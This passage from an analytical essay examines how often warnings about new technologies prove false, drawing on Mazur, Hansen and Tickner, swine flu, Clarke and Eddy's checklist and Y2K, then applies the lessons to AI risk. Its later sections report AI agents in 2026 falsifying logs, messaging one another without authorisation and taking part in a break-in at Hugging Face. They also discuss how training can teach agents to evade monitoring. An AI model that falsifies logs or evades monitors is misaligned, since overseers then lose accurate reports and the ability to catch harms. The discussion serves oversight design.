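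Both examples have the same hit rate, so even someone who remembered every warning that came true could not tell which example is closer to reality. The record of hurricane warnings would not show this either, because a storm service's false positive rate depends on how forecasters use satellites, models and decades of feedback. The rate for technologies depends on how often people with a largely untested argument raise the alarm about something harmless.

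This calculation uses only the fact that somebody gave a warning, but people can also examine the reasons for it. In the less favourable example, the chance of disaster was 3.5 per cent. Suppose researchers test one step of the argument, and that step would hold in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If it holds, the chance of disaster rises to about 25 per cent, and if it fails, the chance drops to about 0.4 per cent. The polyoma experiments were a similar test for recombinant DNA. Once biologists had the results, scientists' general rate of false alarms mattered less.

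### Attempts to count false alarms

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971. He chose old cases because scientists had since learned more about them. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Resources' review of his book, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. That is a false alarm ratio of 42 per cent, well below that of American tornado warnings.

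Mazur's result is not a false positive rate. With a hit rate of 90 per cent, it would fit a false positive rate of 1.3 per cent if 2 per cent of technologies were dangerous, 16 per cent if a fifth were, and 65 per cent if half were. We could tell which is right only with a count of the harmless technologies that drew no warning, and that count is missing.

Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was valid. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions than from government officials or campaign groups. They also tended to appear when few other health scares were in the news. The amount of publicity did not help distinguish valid warnings from invalid ones. The CFC warning fits the first pattern, but so does the warning about recombinant DNA, which seems to have overstated the danger. Rachel Carson's attack on the pesticide DDT fits neither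 pattern, since she wrote as a journalist and citizen, soon after scares about cranberries and thalidomide.

A larger review, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), started from alleged false alarms. It appeared in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume (2001) covered only warnings that people had ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none that they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for examples themselves.

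The researchers searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They checked each one against international scientific reviews or, failing that, national reviews and journal articles. A case counted as a false positive only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

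| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| Evidence unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, which are real dangers that regulators failed to act on. Their count cannot support that conclusion, because all 88 cases came from people complaining of false alarms, and 4 in 88 is only the share of those complaints that Hansen and Tickner upheld. The false negatives came from a separate collection of cases, which the agency's editors chose because people had ignored the warnings. BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary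 principle'* went further and reported that scientists' early alarms about new technologies are "rarely false".

The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. The MMR vaccine scare doesn't count because no authority restricted the vaccine. But it plainly belongs in any count of how often people warn about harmless things, since large studies found no link with autism. Harmlessness is also very hard to prove. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, the list would contain 36 false alarms and 28 real risks.

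In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the review, Cox (2007) objected to the "real risk" group as well. He argued that the review treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and doubtful statistical associations as causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Resources, for example, calls the cranberry scare of 1959 a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as unsettled.

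### A false alarm about a recurrent hazard

Two of the four confirmed false positives concerned natural hazards. One was a corn disease that did less damage in 1971 than American officials had expected based on the previous year. The other was the swine flu of 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919.

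Officials relied heavily on how often epidemics had occurred. Major flu epidemics had struck the United States in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due in about 1977. They also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, but the epidemic never came. The government suspended the programme after 40 million vaccinations because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Although flu is a familiar hazard, two gaps of eleven years were a weak basis for predicting a third.

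The decision may still have been reasonable. Ford asked Congress for $135 million, and the 1968 epidemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented all of a similar loss, it was worthwhile at any probability of an epidemic above about 3.5 per cent. If it would have prevented half, the threshold was about 7 per cent. Lawsuits later roughly doubled the direct cost, which raises both thresholds, but not enough to make the decision obviously wrong.

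### Why people remember the warnings that came true

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R.P. Eddy studied experts who had correctly predicted disasters, including the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima accident, and asked why officials had ignored them. One reason was "initial occurrence syndrome", the habit of dismissing a prediction because nothing like it has happened before. Clarke told Big Think that history is full of things happening for the first time. A lack of precedent is therefore not proof of safety, but it is not evidence of danger either, because every harmless new technology lacks a precedent too.

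Clarke and Eddy's book offers a checklist of 24 factors, called the "Cassandra coefficient" after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, lists several of them. Some describe the decision-makers, who may share responsibility so widely that nobody acts, or may lack the expertise to understand the data. Others describe the person giving the warning, who may have an off-putting personality. Clarke and Eddy let the analyst judge how much weight to give each factor. They then discuss seven current warnings, including those about AI, asteroids, gene editing and pandemics. Covid-19 appeared about two years later, but pandemics have struck many times before, so being right about them is weak evidence that the book is also right about hazards with no precedent.

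The main problem is the choice of cases. In *How Some People Predict Disasters before They Happen*, Clarke says the idea came from noticing that an investigation usually followed a great disaster. Someone who starts from disasters will find warnings that were right. Such a sample can show how common a trait is among people who were right, but the trait helps to identify them only if it is less common among people who were wrong. If 80 per cent of correct warnings and 70 per cent of mistaken ones rest on data, learning that a warning rests on data multiplies the odds that it is correct by only 1.14.

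The book mentions a few failed warnings, but a reviewer on the investment blog Bayesian Investor doubts that its advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes. The reviewer tried the checklist on the warnings about Bernard Madoff, whose investment business was a huge fraud. The person giving the warning scored high but the warning scored low, so the checklist would have given a correct warning fairly low priority. Several other warnings came out as "maybe".

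The same review includes a more useful comparison from Japan, where at least one person who warned about tsunamis persuaded the owners of a nuclear site to protect it adequately. Apparently little in the book distinguishes this person from those whom officials ignored, except perhaps greater confidence or a louder voice. Comparing two warnings about the same hazard, one heeded and one not, can show what persuades people, but showing whom they should believe requires a comparison with mistaken warnings.

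MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* reports Clarke's view that a better sign of a legitimate warning is that the people giving it share their data with other experts and invite them to prove the warning wrong. Mistaken warnings should be refuted more often than correct ones, if experts can test them. For mirror life, critics cannot safely run the decisive experiment, so their failure to refute the warning is weaker evidence that it is right.

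Conversely, if people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, others may later misremember the warning as a false alarm.

### The year 2000 bug

Many early computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so in 2000 a computer might treat "00" as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears of power cuts, failing aircraft and vanished bank records. The warning was easier to check than most warnings about technology, because it gave an exact date and engineers could test systems by setting their clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at a car factory in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. A similar test at a Swedish nuclear plant shut down the reactor.

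Organisations around the world spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs. Few people noticed much trouble on 1 January 2000, but some systems failed. Thomas describes a British laboratory system that miscalculated women's ages, so more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

A quiet New Year was likely whether the danger had always been slight or the repairs had averted a serious one, so the quiet did little to show which explanation was right. Countries that made fewer repairs provide a better test.

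In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) compares English-speaking countries' response to the Y2K bug with that of countries that did less. Italy's official committee first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy for five weeks around New Year 2000. Italy had few problems, and so did eastern European countries that had almost ignored the bug. Quiggin concludes that English-speaking countries wasted most of the money they spent on it, and that most organisations should have fixed faults as they appeared.

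Italy is a weaker comparison than it seems because it spent a good deal on Y2K. The figures Thomas cites for 1999 come to about $97 per telephone line in Italy, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* explains that the £1.6 million often quoted for Italy covered only the running costs of its coordinating body. Countries that started late also benefited from work done elsewhere. Suppliers had already corrected many products, and automatic tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents.

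Failures abroad may also have gone unreported. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the chairman of a US Senate committee says that many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their failures. But nobody could have hidden a national power cut, so underreporting does not show that the most alarming predictions were right.

Small businesses give clearer evidence, since many made no repairs and still had little trouble. Quiggin also cites surveys in which over 70 per cent of companies reported faults before 2000, though the public noticed almost none of these faults. This is good evidence that ordinary offices could safely have waited to make repairs, but much weaker evidence about power stations and air traffic control, because even Italy worked on its critical systems.

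Quiggin thinks that the sceptics' case was clear by mid-1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur that year, but no failures in critical systems had been reported, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That is reasonable, but even a full year with no failures would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an expected five or six in 2000. This calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and the great fear was that one would cause others.

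Both men were defending earlier positions. Quiggin had been a public sceptic in 1999, and Thomas had run the accounting firm Deloitte's international service for fixing the bug. The evidence suggests that the warning was right about some critical systems, which failed in tests, but badly exaggerated the risk to most others. Even Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the risk to some extent.

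Quiggin also explains why managers rarely argued for waiting. A manager who did so risked being blamed for any failure, while one who recommended full repairs was safe, because a quiet New Year would look like a success whether or not the repairs had been needed. If no AI catastrophe happens, it will be similarly unclear whether safeguards prevented one. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by testing the same model with and without a safeguard in a properly isolated setting, as OpenAI began to do after July 2026.

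### Practices that do not need a shared frequency

People can copy some of hazard services' methods, such as watching for precursors, even for a threat that has never occurred. Wirtz, who studies intelligence, describes an older method in which analysts looked for changes in an opponent's military posture that made an attack more likely. He says it fell out of fashion because officials came to expect predictions of who would attack, where and when. AI companies could similarly watch for unauthorised messages between agents or falsified logs without predicting a particular disaster. OpenAI saw such signs in May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

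A warning sign is of little use unless people have agreed beforehand how to respond to it. American tsunami centres have a fixed threshold for a full warning, so staff don't have to debate whether to issue one while the wave is travelling. OpenAI's on-call staff, by contrast, had to decide on the spot in June 2026 whether to stop the ExploitGym test, and they might have stopped it if a rule had already been in place.

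Thresholds can come in stages, so that people take small precautions early and larger ones only after a clearer sign. In 1976, one of the government's vaccine advisers suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until an epidemic looked more certain. Senior officials feared that people would die while the vaccine was on its way to clinics. A staged plan works only if the final step is faster than the threat, and with AI nobody knows how much time there would be.

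Warnings also have to reach someone with the authority to act, and services need drills to test whether warnings do. The emergency coordinator in Kerr County slept through the first alerts, and at OpenAI the people leading the response did not know what another team had seen. Clarke gave a similar example from the credit agency Equifax, where a data scientist repeatedly warned that hackers could get in, but several people shared the responsibility for acting.

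Clarke and Eddy want a National Warning Office in the White House to collect such warnings. Garber points out that their book does not explain how to rank new threats against familiar ones such as hostile states. An office could at least publish its forecasts and score them, as the National Hurricane Center does. It would need to record every technology it examined, including those it judged harmless, and give probabilities and dates where it could. After some decades, these records would begin to supply the missing false positive rate.

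Some long-range warnings are precise enough to check against later measurements. Tide gauge readings, for example, can be used to check a warning Clarke gave at the MIT event. He said that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, well above the 3 metres by 2100 that he gave as the consensus.

### Threats that respond to monitoring

Forecasting a hurricane does not change its course, but people planning an attack may hide their preparations once they know what the other side is watching. An AI system might do the same, and some agents in July 2026 had already tested falsifying their logs on a small scale.

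Monitoring can also lose its value without any deliberate deception. Suppose a company's AI agents cause 100 incidents a month, 90 of a type that monitoring catches nine times in ten and 10 of a type that it catches one time in ten. Suppose also that each round of training removes exactly the behaviour that monitoring caught.

| | Actual incidents | Incidents caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
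| Before training | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| After one round | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| After two rounds | 9 | 1.6 | 18% |

The company has become safer, since actual incidents have fallen by 91 per cent. But detected incidents have fallen by 98 per cent, because most of the remaining incidents are of the kind its monitoring misses. A manager who assumed that monitoring still caught 82 per cent of incidents would estimate about two a month when there were nine.

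This seriously limits how far companies can copy hazard services, but monitoring is still worthwhile. Companies can keep some of their checks out of training, so that training does not select for behaviour that evades them. They can also pay outsiders to try to defeat the monitoring and then publish how often they succeed. Sensors that do not depend on the system's own account of its actions also help. Hugging Face detected the July attack from its own side, regardless of what the agents had written in their logs.

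### When to act on a new technology

The British academic David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that people can change a technology easily while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

The year 2000 bug is a clear example. In the 1960s computer storage was so expensive that leaving out the first two digits of the year made sense, and few programmers expected their work to last until 2000. Quiggin says that by the time politicians took an interest in the late 1990s, it was too late for a cheap solution. CFCs were a similar problem. Companies could quickly replace them in most sprays but relied on them for refrigeration. Mirror life is at the other extreme because nobody depends on mirror bacteria. They are therefore easiest to forbid now, when people also know least about them.

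Delay has advantages as well. Someone who waits may learn that the danger is not real, or may find a cheaper remedy, as the countries that started late on the year 2000 bug did. Let *p* be the probability that a technology is dangerous, *c*₁ the cost of acting now and *c*₂ the cost of acting later. Let *d* be the damage done before people find out. If waiting does reveal the truth, it is cheaper on average when

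*p*(*c*₂ + *d*) < *c*₁.

If *p* is 5 per cent, waiting is better as long as the later cost and the damage together stay below 20 times the cost of acting now. That is likely for a faulty office program, which staff can repair on the day it fails. If the first clear evidence of danger is a catastrophe that nobody can stop, *c*₂ drops out and *d* is the whole loss. The condition is then the ordinary cost-loss rule, and waiting has no advantage.
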